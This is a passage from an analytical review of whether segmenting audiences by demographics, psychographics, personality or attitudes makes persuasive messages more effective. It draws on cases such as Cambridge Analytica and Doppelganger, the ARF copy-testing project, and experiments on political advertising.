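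The researchers also say that GoLaxy ran influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and Lawfare names the 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election as targets. Public accounts of the papers do not include measurements of the messages' effect in either place, and without them nobody can tell whether the psychological profiles helped.

Commercial incentives are a reason to give such papers less weight, but not to dismiss them. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) finds that for-profit firms have become a structural part of Chinese censorship, surveillance and propaganda, so GoLaxy's claim to serve the state is plausible. But a firm in that market needs to convince officials that its product works, and the officials may have no independent way to check.

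### The Social Design Agency papers

Papers from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, show the same incentives more clearly. The agency was one of the organisations behind "Doppelganger", a campaign that imitated Western newspapers' websites. In September 2024, a consortium of European journalists published material from a leak, and the US Justice Department released some of the agency's planning documents with an FBI affidavit.

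The planners of one American project listed their audiences as residents of swing states, Hispanic Americans, American Jews, gamers, and users of Reddit and image boards. These categories are places, ethnic groups and media habits, although such campaigns are often discussed as psychological warfare. The list could help the agency decide where to post and what subjects to raise, but it contains no prediction of which of two messages would work better on, say, gamers.

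The agency certainly produced propaganda. It built the fake sites and claimed almost 34 million comments in its papers for the first four months of 2024, though some of these may have had few or no real readers. The planners also set targets as percentages in opinion polls, but meeting a target wouldn't show that the propaganda had worked. American support for aid to Ukraine could fall because of the cost, the news from the front or what politicians said at home, and the agency could still tell its sponsors it had met its target.

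Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who examined the leak, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the agency exaggerated its impact and presented Western reports exposing its campaigns as proof of success. Its staff had little reason to look for better evidence when alarmed newspaper articles could help them justify their budget to their sponsors in the Kremlin.

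## Do lifestyle, personality and attitude types predict how people respond?

Simulmatics and the Social Design Agency sorted people mostly by demographic traits, party, place and media habits. Market researchers also tried sorting people by psychology. In the mid-1960s, some argued that age, sex and education explained too little about why people buy things, and the researcher Emanuel Demby began calling the psychological approach "psychographics".

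### How researchers build a typology

To build a typology, researchers usually start with a long questionnaire, in which a sample of people rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I try new brands before my friends do". The researchers then use factor analysis, a technique that finds statements whose answers are correlated, to replace many answers with a few scores. If people who try new brands also tend to like travel and dislike routine, a single score for novelty-seeking can replace all three answers.

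Cluster analysis then groups people with similar scores. One common method starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average scores of its group, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. The researchers name the groups, for example "Adventurers", and look for the few questions that best reproduce the grouping. A client can use these questions to assign new people to types without the full questionnaire.

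The method will find clusters even when the population contains no distinct types. Suppose scores for novelty-seeking are spread evenly from 0 to 100. An analyst who asks for two clusters will get one from 0 to 50 and another from 50 to 100, which together account for 75 percent of the variance in the scores. Three clusters will account for 89 percent and four for 94 percent, because cutting an even spread into *k* equal slices leaves only 1/*k*² of the variance inside the slices. The analyst can easily mistake these figures for evidence of real types, even though the two-cluster split groups a person who scores 49 with one who scores 2 rather than with one who scores 51.

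In *Using clustering of rankings to explain brand preferences*, Müllensiefen, Hennig and Howells (2017) assumed that preferences vary continuously and treated clusters as a practical way of dividing them. They asked people to rank 25 brands, five in each of five product categories, and tried grouping the people by their rankings into two to ten clusters. No number of clusters stood out as the natural one, so they suggest that marketers base the number on how many segments they can afford to address separately.

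They also tested whether personality and demographic traits predicted a person's cluster. Among 343 young Londoners, they predicted it with up to 70 percent accuracy, and personality mattered more when there were more clusters. Among 355 people from a more varied Scottish panel, the personality results did not replicate, and the more flexible of their two statistical models did not clearly beat a baseline guess. The brands were chosen to suit young adults, which may explain part of the difference.

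*Assessing the Reliability of Psychographic Analyses* says that users of lifestyle research have long worried about such instability. It proposes checking results with the jackknife, in which an analyst leaves out part of the sample, repeats the analysis, and sees how much the answer changes. This is a sensible check on reliability, but it can't show that the types are real. In the example above, the analyst would find a boundary near 50 in almost any large sample, although nothing special happens at 50.

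### Lifestyle types

Early lifestyle surveys asked about activities, interests and opinions, often with hundreds of statements. William Wells reviewed this work in *Psychographics: A Critical Review* (1975), which includes a profile of heavy buyers of shotgun ammunition. They were much more likely than non-buyers to enjoy hunting and camping, and more likely to think they would do well in a fist fight. This profile might help a copywriter who has never met a hunter. It is less impressive as a prediction, because buying a lot of shotgun ammunition almost implies an interest in hunting. Müllensiefen and colleagues cite Wells's review among the criticisms that psychographics explains only a little of the variance in consumers' choices.

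The best-known commercial typology is Values and Lifestyles (VALS), which Arnold Mitchell and his colleagues at the research institute SRI developed in 1978. It drew on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory of needs and the sociologist David Riesman's work on American character, and sorted American adults into nine types, including "Belongers" and "Achievers". According to *The Framework*, an account of VALS by its owner, the system predicted consumers' behavior less well as attitudes changed during the 1980s. Between 1986 and 1989, its developers rebuilt it around personality, which they considered more stable than shared values.

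Academic researchers had a simpler alternative, the List of Values, which contains nine values such as security, self-respect and a sense of accomplishment. Many studies classified people only by the value they ranked highest. This is quick, but it discards a lot of information. Someone who values security and self-respect almost equally may rank a different one first next week and change type.

*On Comparing Alternative Segmentation Schemes* (Novak and MacEvoy, 1990) compared VALS and the List of Values with ordinary demographic variables. Müllensiefen and colleagues report that demographics accounted for a median of 4 percent of the variance in outcomes (R²), VALS for 2.6 percent and the List of Values for 1.1 percent. The original VALS questionnaire also included demographic questions, so part of its 2.6 percent may have come from demographics.

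Defenders of psychographics reasonably reply that an R² this low can hide a commercially useful difference. Suppose 12 percent of people belong to some type, and 20 percent of them buy a product, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Type then accounts for about 1 percent of the variance in buying, because most people in both groups don't buy. But an advertiser who can reach the type cheaply will find twice as many customers per thousand people as among everyone else.

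But the reply doesn't show that types find those customers better than demographics do. Sandy, Gosling and Durant (2013) compared demographics with personality as predictors of behaviour in a sample of more than 45,000 people, and both explained surprisingly little. Müllensiefen and colleagues note that most of the models explained less than 10 percent of the variance even with both sets of variables combined. Which set did better depended heavily on the behaviour, so we can't assume that either will generally predict better.

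Fennell, Allenby and colleagues (2003) found in *The Effectiveness of Demographic and Psychographic Variables* that a large set of personal characteristics predicted whether people used a type of product, but not which brand they preferred, because the characteristics were related to the use of every brand in the same way. A psychographic profile might identify likely dog-food buyers, for example, without indicating which dog food they will buy. The marketing scientist Byron Sharp makes the same point about ice cream. He thinks some buyers choose vanilla more often than others do, but that buyers don't divide into vanilla people and strawberry people.

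None of these studies measured the effect of a message. Two people who buy the same brand might still respond to different advertisements for it, so the results do not rule out that different messages work better for different types. But they weaken the usual argument for expecting this, which is that types want different things and so need different appeals.

### Do purchased audiences contain the right people?

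A typology is of little use to an advertiser who can't tell which type a person belongs to. Few consumers have filled in a psychographic questionnaire, so advertisers often buy audiences from data brokers, which infer people's characteristics from their browsing. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, tested more than 90 of these audiences from 19 brokers in three field studies. They checked age, gender, and interest in sports, travel and fitness, according to *Researchers Lift the Curtain Behind the Black Box of Data Broker Records*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

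The audiences varied greatly in quality. According to *Frontier Papers*, a set of reading notes on marketing research, automated campaigns in the first study delivered only 59 percent of their advertising to the intended group. It also reports a separate test of the brokers' profiles, in which only 24.4 percent of the people identified belonged to the target group, slightly fewer than the 26.5 percent expected from choosing people at random. The audiences based on interests were more accurate.

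Accuracy needs to be compared with chance, though. If 80 percent of adults have some interest in sports, a broker who labels everyone a sports fan will be right 80 percent of the time. *Frontier Papers* puts the extra cost of optimised advertising at about 151 percent, so it has to reach the right people 2.5 times as often as untargeted advertising to match its cost per person reached in the target group. If a quarter of the population belongs to that group, this requires an accuracy of about 63 percent. Neumann and colleagues concluded that the extra expense is often not worth it for the most common consumer audiences.

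Misclassification also reduces any benefit from matching messages to types. In the invented leaflet example, where the two leaflets had equal averages overall, leaflet A beat leaflet B by 6 points among waverers and lost by about 2.6 points among everyone else. If only 59 percent of a purchased "wavering" audience are waverers, and the rest are a random mixture of the other two groups, A's advantage falls to (0.59 × 6) − (0.41 × 2.6), or about 2.5 points, and if only 24 percent are waverers, A does worse than B.

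### Matching advertisements to personality

The best-known evidence for psychological targeting comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns that Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran for *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected users who had "liked" pages that earlier questionnaire data associated with a particular trait. This is a rough measure of personality, and its errors would normally make any real effect of matching ads to personality look smaller.

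The first campaign sold beauty products to women. Extraverts and introverts each saw advertisements written for extraverts ("Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)") and for introverts ("Beauty doesn't have to shout"). The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. People who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were about 1.5 times as likely to buy as those who saw one that didn't. The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a liking for novelty. Matching the advertisement to the person's openness produced 38 percent more clicks and 31 percent more installations.

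Both campaigns were well designed to test for a category-by-message interaction because each type of person saw each type of advertisement. The third campaign, a weaker test, promoted a puzzle game only to people whom the researchers classed as introverts. It compared an advertisement written for introverts with the game's standard one. According to The Psychologist, people were 1.3 times as likely to click on the introverted advertisement and 1.2 times as likely to get the game. But the researchers did not show the two versions to extraverts, who might also have preferred the introverted one, so it may simply have been a better advertisement.

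These large relative gains are small in absolute terms. In the beauty campaign, about one person in 8,000 bought something. If equal numbers saw matched and mismatched advertisements, matching raised purchases from about 10 to 15 per 100,000 people reached. That increase could still be worthwhile for a company that can advertise to millions of people at little extra cost. The result is much weaker evidence that psychological targeting could change a person's vote or political beliefs.

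Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses the audience, but Facebook's algorithm selects which members of that audience see each advertisement, favoring those most likely to respond to it. The people who saw the matched advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the mismatched one. Suppose keen shoppers make all the purchases. If they are 15 percent of the people who see one advertisement and 10 percent of those who see the other, the first will sell 50 percent more even if the two are equally persuasive.

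Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, and the pattern of those results gives them some support. If the algorithm had simply found better customers for the extraverted advertisement, that advertisement would have done better among introverts too, and there would have been no matching effect. The algorithm could have produced a matching effect only by finding better customers for whichever advertisement suited each audience.

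This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it. An algorithm that learns from early responses can magnify a small initial difference, whether it came from personality or luck. With only four combinations of advertisement and audience in a campaign, luck could also produce the predicted pattern. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Where A/B Testing Goes Wrong*, show that the comparison tools platforms offer advertisers have the same problem, because the platform can still deliver each version to a different mix of users. A convincing replication would assign individuals to advertisements at random and keep the algorithm from choosing which of them see the advertisements.

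Researchers can avoid the delivery problem by showing advertisements to people in a survey. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative AI*, found that people rated political advertisements that matched their personality as somewhat more persuasive. This supports matching, but the ratings measure perceived effectiveness, and people can rate an advertisement highly without changing their minds.

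### What investigators found at Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, made psychographic targeting famous. Its parent group, SCL, obtained data that an academic's personality-quiz app had collected from Facebook users and their friends. Facebook estimated that this covered up to 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica claimed it could use such data to predict voters' personalities and tailor messages to them.

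The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, examined the company's equipment and records. In a letter to Parliament in October 2020, the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, reported that SCL's methods were mostly well-recognised processes using commonly available technology. She thought the company might have exaggerated when it advertised more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults.

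She found that SCL's models had some success in predicting the characteristics of people whose data SCL had used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some of the company's staff doubted the accuracy of its work and worried about the difference between what it told clients and what it could do.

The investigation was about the use of personal data, and the Commissioner did not measure whether any advertisement changed a vote, so her findings don't prove that the targeting had no effect. But for the targeting to work, the company had to infer a voter's personality correctly, write a message that was more persuasive to people with that personality, and deliver it to the right person. The investigation gives good reason to doubt that the company inferred personality correctly, and the company never published a controlled test of whether matching messages to personality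 made them more persuasive.

### Six kinds of opinion about climate change

Attitudes to the subject of a message ought to predict responses better than lifestyle or personality, which are less closely related to any particular message. Climate change is one of the most thoroughly studied examples. Edward Maibach, Anthony Leiserowitz and their colleagues surveyed 2,164 American adults in 2008 and used 36 questions about beliefs, involvement, behaviour and policy preferences to identify six groups, which they called Global Warming's Six Americas.

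| Segment | Share of adults in 2008 | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 18% | Convinced that climate change is serious and already taking action |
| Concerned | 33% | Convinced that it is a problem but less personally involved |
| Cautious | 19% | Inclined to believe in it but unsure |
| Disengaged | 12% | Has given it little thought |
| Doubtful | 11% | Unsure that it is happening, or thinks that its causes are natural |
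| Dismissive | 7% | Convinced that it is not a problem |

The segments predict support for climate policy well. The Alarmed overwhelmingly favour action to cut emissions, while many of the Dismissive oppose it. But this is an easy test because the original questionnaire included policy preferences. A harder test would measure the segments first and see whether they predicted later donations, votes or energy use better than political party did.

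Five of the six segments lie more or less in order along a single scale of concern. The Disengaged are the exception, because they differ from the Cautious more in how little they have thought about global warming than in what they believe. The project's short form, published in 2018, assigns people to segments with only four questions, all of which largely measure concern. They ask how important global warming is to the respondent, how worried they are about it, how much they think it will harm them personally, and how much they think it will harm future generations.

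A forecaster could therefore use a person's score on one scale for most predictions. If scores follow a bell curve and policy support rises with them in a straight line, cutting the scale into two halves loses about 36 percent of the variance in support that the full scale could explain. Cutting it into six well-placed groups loses only about 6 percent. But segments that are just slices of the scale can't predict better than the full scale when the relationship is a straight line. They are mainly a convenience, since campaign staff will find it easier to discuss "the Cautious" than people who score between 2.4 and 2.9.

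Dividing an audience into types would be more valuable if the types responded to different messages. Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and Leiserowitz tested this in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change* (2012). They randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read an article that presented climate change as a problem for the environment, public health or national security. Across audience types, the health article was the most likely to produce emotions that favour action, such as hope. The national security article may have backfired among the Doubtful and the Dismissive by making them angry.

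The anger suggests that the segments responded differently, but the health article may still have been the best choice for all of them, so the result doesn't show that they needed different articles. The experiment measured emotions, not lasting changes in policy support. With six segments and three articles, each combination had only about 63 readers on average, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences or found some by chance.

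However, Hine and colleagues (2016), in *Preaching to different choirs*, divided Australians into alarmed, uncommitted and dismissive groups and found that some message features affected one group's intentions to prepare for climate change but not another's. Intentions are closer to behaviour than emotions are, though people don't always carry them out.

A much larger experiment found that attitudes can predict who will respond. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small and largely limited to people who were not climate sceptics. A campaign could use this result to avoid spending money on sceptics, but not to match interventions to everyone else. Pooled experiments with many messages can show how to match them better than a single study can. The most effective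 intervention also depended on the outcome. Reducing the psychological distance to climate change strengthened beliefs most, while writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support most. A campaign therefore has to choose which outcome it wants to change before it can identify the best message for any type.

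## How well do pretests and expert judgement pick the message that works?

An advertiser who cannot match messages to audience types can still look for the one message that works best on the whole audience. Any targeting scheme also depends on telling better messages from worse ones, because the campaign must choose the best message for each group.

### What a copy test measures

A copy test is a commercial pretest of an advertisement's content, which advertisers call its copy. Some testing firms show the commercial during ordinary television broadcasts, and others show it in a laboratory. In *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project*, Haley and Baldinger (1991) describe a laboratory version in which researchers recruit people in shopping centres to watch a ten-minute programme. The programme has a single break of three 30-second commercials, and the researchers are testing only one of them.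 The interview takes about half an hour and includes questions about two other kinds of product, so that viewers can't easily guess the purpose.

To measure recall, the interviewer asks whether the viewer remembers a commercial for, say, soap, and if so, for which brand. To measure liking, the viewer rates the commercial on a five-point scale from "I liked it very much" to "I disliked it very much". For stated persuasion, the interviewer asks the viewer to rate the brand or say how likely they are to buy it.

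A brand rating means little without a baseline or control group, because a famous brand will score well even after a useless commercial. American agencies published nine principles of sound copy testing in 1982, and Pechmann and Andrews (2010) added this requirement as a tenth.

Recall and persuasion scores are not interchangeable. Blair (2000), whose company sold copy tests, reports an experiment on 18 commercials in which a second viewing nearly doubled recall but left persuasion scores almost unchanged.

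### Five pairs of commercials

The Advertising Research Foundation (ARF), an American industry body, wanted to learn which of these measures predict sales. Its committee calculated that a complete experiment would need 6,480 conditions and cost about $2 billion, so it instead looked for pairs of commercials for the same brand in which one was already known to sell more. The evidence came from split-cable tests, in which a cable company sends different commercials to different households and researchers compare what the households buy.

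The committee wanted ten pairs of commercials but found only five. In each pair, the better commercial had sold between 8 and 41 percent more. Researchers then ran all ten commercials through six kinds of copy test, three in laboratories and three on air, with 400 to 500 people in each test. Guessing would pick the better seller half the time.

| Measure | How often it picked the better seller |
|---|---|
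| Agreement that the commercial is "one of the best I've seen recently" | 93% |
| Average liking of the commercial | 87% |
| Recall of the brand, with only the type of product as a cue | 87% |
| Agreement that the commercial told the viewer something new | 87% |
| Average overall rating of the brand | 84% |
| First brand that comes to mind for the type of product | 73% |
| Recall of the commercial's main point | 60% |

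The success of liking surprised the industry, which had generally believed that advertisements were meant to sell and that it didn't much matter whether people enjoyed them. Asking people whether they would definitely buy the product gave a statistically significant and correct answer in only 5 percent of tests, below the 20 percent Haley and Baldinger expected by chance.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. The 93 percent is 14 correct answers out of 15, but the 15 tests used the same five pairs of commercials three times. A worthless measure has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five pairs right. Rossiter and Eagleson (1994), in *Conclusions from the ARF's Copy Research Validity Project*, count 35 measures, so about one of them should have a perfect record by luck alone. Liking may well be a good predictor, but the best score among so many measures will usually overstate how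 well that measure predicts.

A more serious limitation is that the committee chose only pairs with a known winner, and rejected some whose sales differed by just one or two percentage points. An advertiser with two new commercials doesn't know whether they differ at all, and a copy test will usually score one higher even if they don't. The project therefore shows that some copy tests can detect large differences in sales, but not how often they pick a winner when there isn't one.

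The ARF handled the testing firms' commercial interests sensibly. The firms paid for the on-air tests they ran, but the ARF kept their identities secret and the firms agreed not to promote their results.

### Sales tests and sellers' claims

In *How TV-Advertising Works*, Lodish and colleagues (1995) analysed 389 split-cable tests, some comparing different commercials and others comparing different amounts of advertising. They used sponsors' answers to questionnaires about 140 of the tests to check common beliefs about what makes advertising work. They did not find that standard recall or persuasion scores were strongly related to sales.

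This result is less encouraging than the ARF's, but the two don't really contradict each other. The larger collection included tests in which advertising made little or no difference to sales, leaving no effect for a copy test to detect. It also combined scores from different tests, which could have hidden a good measure among poor ones. Hu, Lodish and Krieger later updated the work in *An Analysis of Real World TV Advertising Tests*, but they could not settle the matter without the detailed questionnaires.

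Firms that sell pretests report much better results. In one seller's database of 332 cases, persuasion scores correlated with changes in market share at 0.71 and 0.72, which would account for about half of the variation in those changes. The firm had an obvious interest in a high figure, and the correlations were calculated across different brands. A new product with something to announce may score well and gain customers quickly, while a familiar soap does neither. That would produce a high correlation even if the test could not tell which of two commercials for the same soap was better. The ARF's pairs avoid this problem because both commercials advertise the same brand.

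Researchers testing a checklist of persuasion principles compared several methods on 96 matched pairs of print advertisements. Copy tests picked the more effective advertisement in 57 percent of pairs, and people with some expertise in advertising did so in 55 percent. Novices who scored the advertisements against the checklist reached 75 percent. But the researchers had chosen practical products that people think hard about before buying, because they expected the principles to work best for those products.

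### When people rate a message as persuasive

Health campaigns often have no sales figures to check, so many choose messages by perceived effectiveness. They show several messages to members of the target audience, ask how persuasive each one is, and use the one rated highest.

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages that had been both rated for persuasiveness and tested for their actual effect. The message rated more persuasive had the larger measured effect in 58 percent of the pairs, a rate he could not distinguish from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between the messages' rank in perceived effectiveness and their rank in measured effect was −0.05.

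Several health-communication researchers replied that year. Joseph Cappella defended perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure, and Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke argued that the success of real health campaigns supported using it in planning. Defenders of the measure could also cite a pooled analysis of 40 cases, which found an average correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of a message and their own attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

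O'Keefe replied that this correlation is about differences between people, while a campaign has to choose between messages. In an invented example, half of a group of smokers already plan to quit. They rate advertisement A 8 out of 10 and advertisement B 7, while the other smokers rate A 4 and B 3. After seeing A, 30 percent of those who planned to quit do so, as do 5 percent of the others. After seeing B, the figures are 32 and 7 percent. People who give high ratings are much more likely to quit, so ratings and quitting are correlated. But in both groups, A gets higher ratings even though more people quit after seeing B.

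He is right about the logic, but the same point weakens the argument from successful campaigns, because a campaign may work even if its planners picked the second-best advertisement. Supporters have since produced stronger evidence in a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports that vaping-prevention advertisements that participants initially found more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. That result is a reason not to dismiss ratings altogether, but we can't tell from one trial on one subject how often ratings pick the better of two messages in general.

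Ratings were less predictive in *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a series of experiments early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated several short messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups of people. All four increased intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with no message, but none consistently beat a standard public health message. A message that appealed to reciprocity seemed to win in one study, but not in another about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions.

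Campaigns can pretest messages with a questionnaire instead of measuring behaviour, provided that the questionnaire measures how much each message changes people's answers and doesn't just ask them how persuasive it is. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

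### Scanning brains

Neuroscientists have looked for a measure that doesn't depend on people's opinions of a message. In 2025 Christin Scholz and colleagues pooled 16 brain-imaging studies that covered more than 500 people and 700 messages. They found that activity in brain regions associated with reward and with thinking about other people tended to be higher for messages that were more effective, both among the people scanned and among larger audiences.

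The result is interesting because scans of a few dozen people might reveal something about a message that thousands of others will see. But an average association across many messages does not show that scans can reliably identify the better of two. Because scans are expensive, a campaign would also need evidence that they choose messages better than a randomised survey costing the same, and the pooled analysis did not make that comparison.

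### Asking the experts

Campaigns often rely on experienced staff or consultants to choose a message. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of 172 written messages that practitioners had used on 21 political issues, in a survey experiment with about 67,000 Americans. More than 1,500 practitioners and a large sample of the public tried to predict the results.

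Practitioners and laypeople both did barely better than chance. Laypeople greatly overestimated the size of the effects, but after the researchers adjusted for that, practitioners were not meaningfully better at predicting which messages would work. Highly experienced practitioners and self-described experts on the issue did no better. Joshua Kalla concluded that practitioners have "fairly poor intuitions" about persuasion, according to AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

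One reason may be that practitioners rarely get useful feedback. A consultant learns whether the candidate won, but not whether a different advertisement would have won more votes, so he can work on many campaigns without finding out which of his guesses about messages were right.

Large trials that compare many treatments at once are a fairly hard test for forecasters. Katherine Milkman and colleagues tried 54 programmes to encourage exercise on more than 61,000 members of an American gym chain, and outside judges failed to predict which would work best. Milkman and colleagues later tested 22 text reminders about flu vaccination on nearly 690,000 pharmacy customers, and neither experts nor laypeople predicted the most effective one.

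Experts have done better in some trials. In *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts about 25 attempts to strengthen Americans' democratic attitudes. Academics and practitioners both forecast the results better than the public. Academics correctly identified more of the failures, while practitioners identified more of the successes. An organisation might therefore prefer to ask practitioners if it can run only one intervention, and academics if it wants to shorten a long list.

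*Politicizing mask-wearing* describes a trial in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted the effects of seven messages on Republicans and Democrats separately. Their forecasts were correlated with the results, and academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. Forecasts were less accurate for Democrats, partly because the messages had little effect on them. Forecasters may have assumed that Democrats would respond more because they generally had more favourable attitudes to masks, which would confuse existing attitudes with the effect of the messages.

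### A complete archive of campaign tests

A randomised pretest avoids these problems because it measures each message's effect directly. Whether it is worth the expense depends mainly on how much the messages differ in effect.

The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed is the best evidence on this because it includes every qualifying experiment on the platform, so campaigns could not hide disappointing results. Three of the eight authors worked for Swayable, the company that sold the tests, and a fourth had worked there before. Swayable benefits commercially from the finding that tests are valuable, although the academics had an agreement that let them publish whatever they found.

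In 2018, the average advertisement increased support for its candidate, measured immediately afterwards, by about 2.3 percentage points. In 2020, the increase was 1.2 points in contests below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. After the researchers removed the variation that sampling error would produce, the standard deviations of the advertisements' effects were about 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points respectively. On average, this is about half the mean effect, so advertisements that are 50 percent better than average are fairly common.

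It is hard to predict which advertisement will work best. The researchers coded features such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts, and checked whether each one predicted effectiveness in different elections. They had 39 opportunities to find a consistent result and found one. "Pushier" advertisements did more to improve opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 contests, but the pattern did not hold for vote choice. Strategists in 2020 would have had little reason to trust lessons from the 2018 results about what makes a good advertisement.

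### How much of a lead to believe

A randomised pretest also makes mistakes, and picking the message with the highest score makes them worse. Suppose that the true effects of a campaign's messages vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the pretest estimates each one with a standard error of 2 points. (If the outcome is a yes-or-no answer that splits the audience evenly, that requires about 625 people per message.) Variances add, so the estimates have a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, of which only 1 comes from real differences:

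share of the lead to believe = 1² / (1² + 2²) = 0.2

We should therefore expect a message that beats the average by 4 points in the pretest to beat it by only 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points in reality. Statisticians call this correction shrinkage. It is needed because exceptional messages are rare in this example but large errors are common, so when a message stands out in the pretest, the result is usually due largely to chance.

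Testing more messages increases the apparent lead of the winner. If the campaign tests ten messages and all the quantities follow bell curves, the winner will lead the average by about 3.4 points in a typical pretest, but its true lead will average only 0.7 points. The campaign should still use the winner, since no other message is expected to do better. But it should not expect a 3.4-point lead, or conclude that something went wrong if a second test finds a much smaller one. The reciprocity message in the COVID-19 experiments may have been an example.

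Shrinkage can change which message is chosen when some messages have had larger tests than others. Suppose message A leads by 5 points with an error of 4, and message B leads by 2 points with an error of 1. After shrinkage, A's lead is 5 × 1/17, or about 0.3 points, and B's is 2 × 1/2, or 1 point, so B is the better choice despite its lower raw score.

To apply the correction, a campaign has to know how much true effects usually vary, which it can learn from the archive but not from a single small test. The table uses the variation in effects on vote choice within experiments, because a campaign chooses among its own advertisements. The last two columns assume an invented standard error of one point for each advertisement.

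| Contests | Average effect (points) | Standard deviation of true effects | Share of a lead to believe | Expected gain from using the winner of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.27 | 1.26 | 61% | 1.15 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.37 | 12% | 0.15 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.33 | 10% | 0.12 |

The same pretest would have been very useful in 2018, when the expected gain was about half of the average effect, but in 2020 the expected gain was only 13 or 14 percent of the average effect. For the 2020 contests below the presidency, the data are compatible with all messages in the same experiment having the same true effect on vote choice.

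Whether such a gain is worth paying for depends on the budget. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to make each advertisement, $2.50 for each person in a test, and $200 in advertising for each vote gained. With media budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the best strategy was to spend about 10 to 13 percent on making and testing alternatives. Spending 10 percent this way leaves 90 percent for airtime, so the winning advertisement has to be at least 11 percent better than average to break even. On the figures in the table, testing would have done much better than break even in 2018 but only slightly better in 2020.

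The simulation also assumes that if effects are smaller in real life than in a survey, they shrink by the same proportion for every advertisement. But an advertisement that holds the attention of people who have agreed to watch it may do much worse with viewers who can leave the room. The survey could then pick the wrong advertisement no matter how many people took part.

Noise in a trial also makes forecasters look worse than they are. In the example with a true spread of 1 point and an error of 2, someone who knew the true effects would agree with the trial about which of two messages was better only 65 percent of the time. Perceived effectiveness, with a hit rate of 58 percent, and political practitioners, who barely beat chance, may therefore be slightly better at picking messages than those results suggest. But noise does not explain why the practitioners did not beat the public, because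 the researchers scored both groups against the same results.

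## How much does the best message differ from one category to another?

Sorting an audience into categories helps a campaign only if some category would respond better to an advertisement other than the one that works best overall. Otherwise, the campaign can send the same advertisement to everybody.

### Fifty-nine experiments in one election

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), looked for differences of this kind during the 2016 American presidential election. In each of 29 weeks between March and November, they recruited a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people and divided it at random. Some people watched one or two campaign advertisements, while a control group watched an advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidate on a five-point scale and said how they intended to vote. Altogether,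 34,000 people took part in 59 experimental comparisons of 49 advertisements. Because the method stayed the same, it can't explain differences between weeks, as it often can when reviewers compare studies by different teams.

On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points in the intended direction and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, though the effect on vote choice was not clearly different from zero. The true effects varied around these averages with standard deviations of about 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for vote choice. Attack advertisements worked about as well as promotional ones, and advertisements from outside groups worked about as well as those from the candidates.

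Party also mattered little. Democrats' ratings moved 0.035 points more than Republicans', with a standard error of 0.035, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one of about 0.1 points. Democrats responded more to advertisements for their own side (0.106 points) than to Republican ones (−0.026), while Republicans responded about equally to both. But a campaign can't do much with that result, because it chooses only among advertisements for its own candidate.

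When Coppock and colleagues divided people by party and by whether they lived in a closely fought state, the true effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. They reasonably call this small on a five-point scale, but it is three times the average effect, and a formal test rejected the hypothesis that all the subgroups' ratings had moved equally. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the P value from the same test for vote choice from 0.96 to 0.096. So there is some evidence that the advertisements affected different groups' opinions differently, but much less that they affected their votes differently. The surveys also didn't measure personality or moral values, and categories based on those might have predicted responses better.

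### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock makes a broader version of this argument in his book *Persuasion in Parallel*. In survey experiments on policy questions, he finds that people on opposite sides of an issue tend to move in the same direction, and by similar small amounts, when they receive the same argument. Suppose 80 percent of liberals and 30 percent of conservatives support a higher minimum wage, and an article in favour raises support by three points in each group. The groups would still be 50 points apart.

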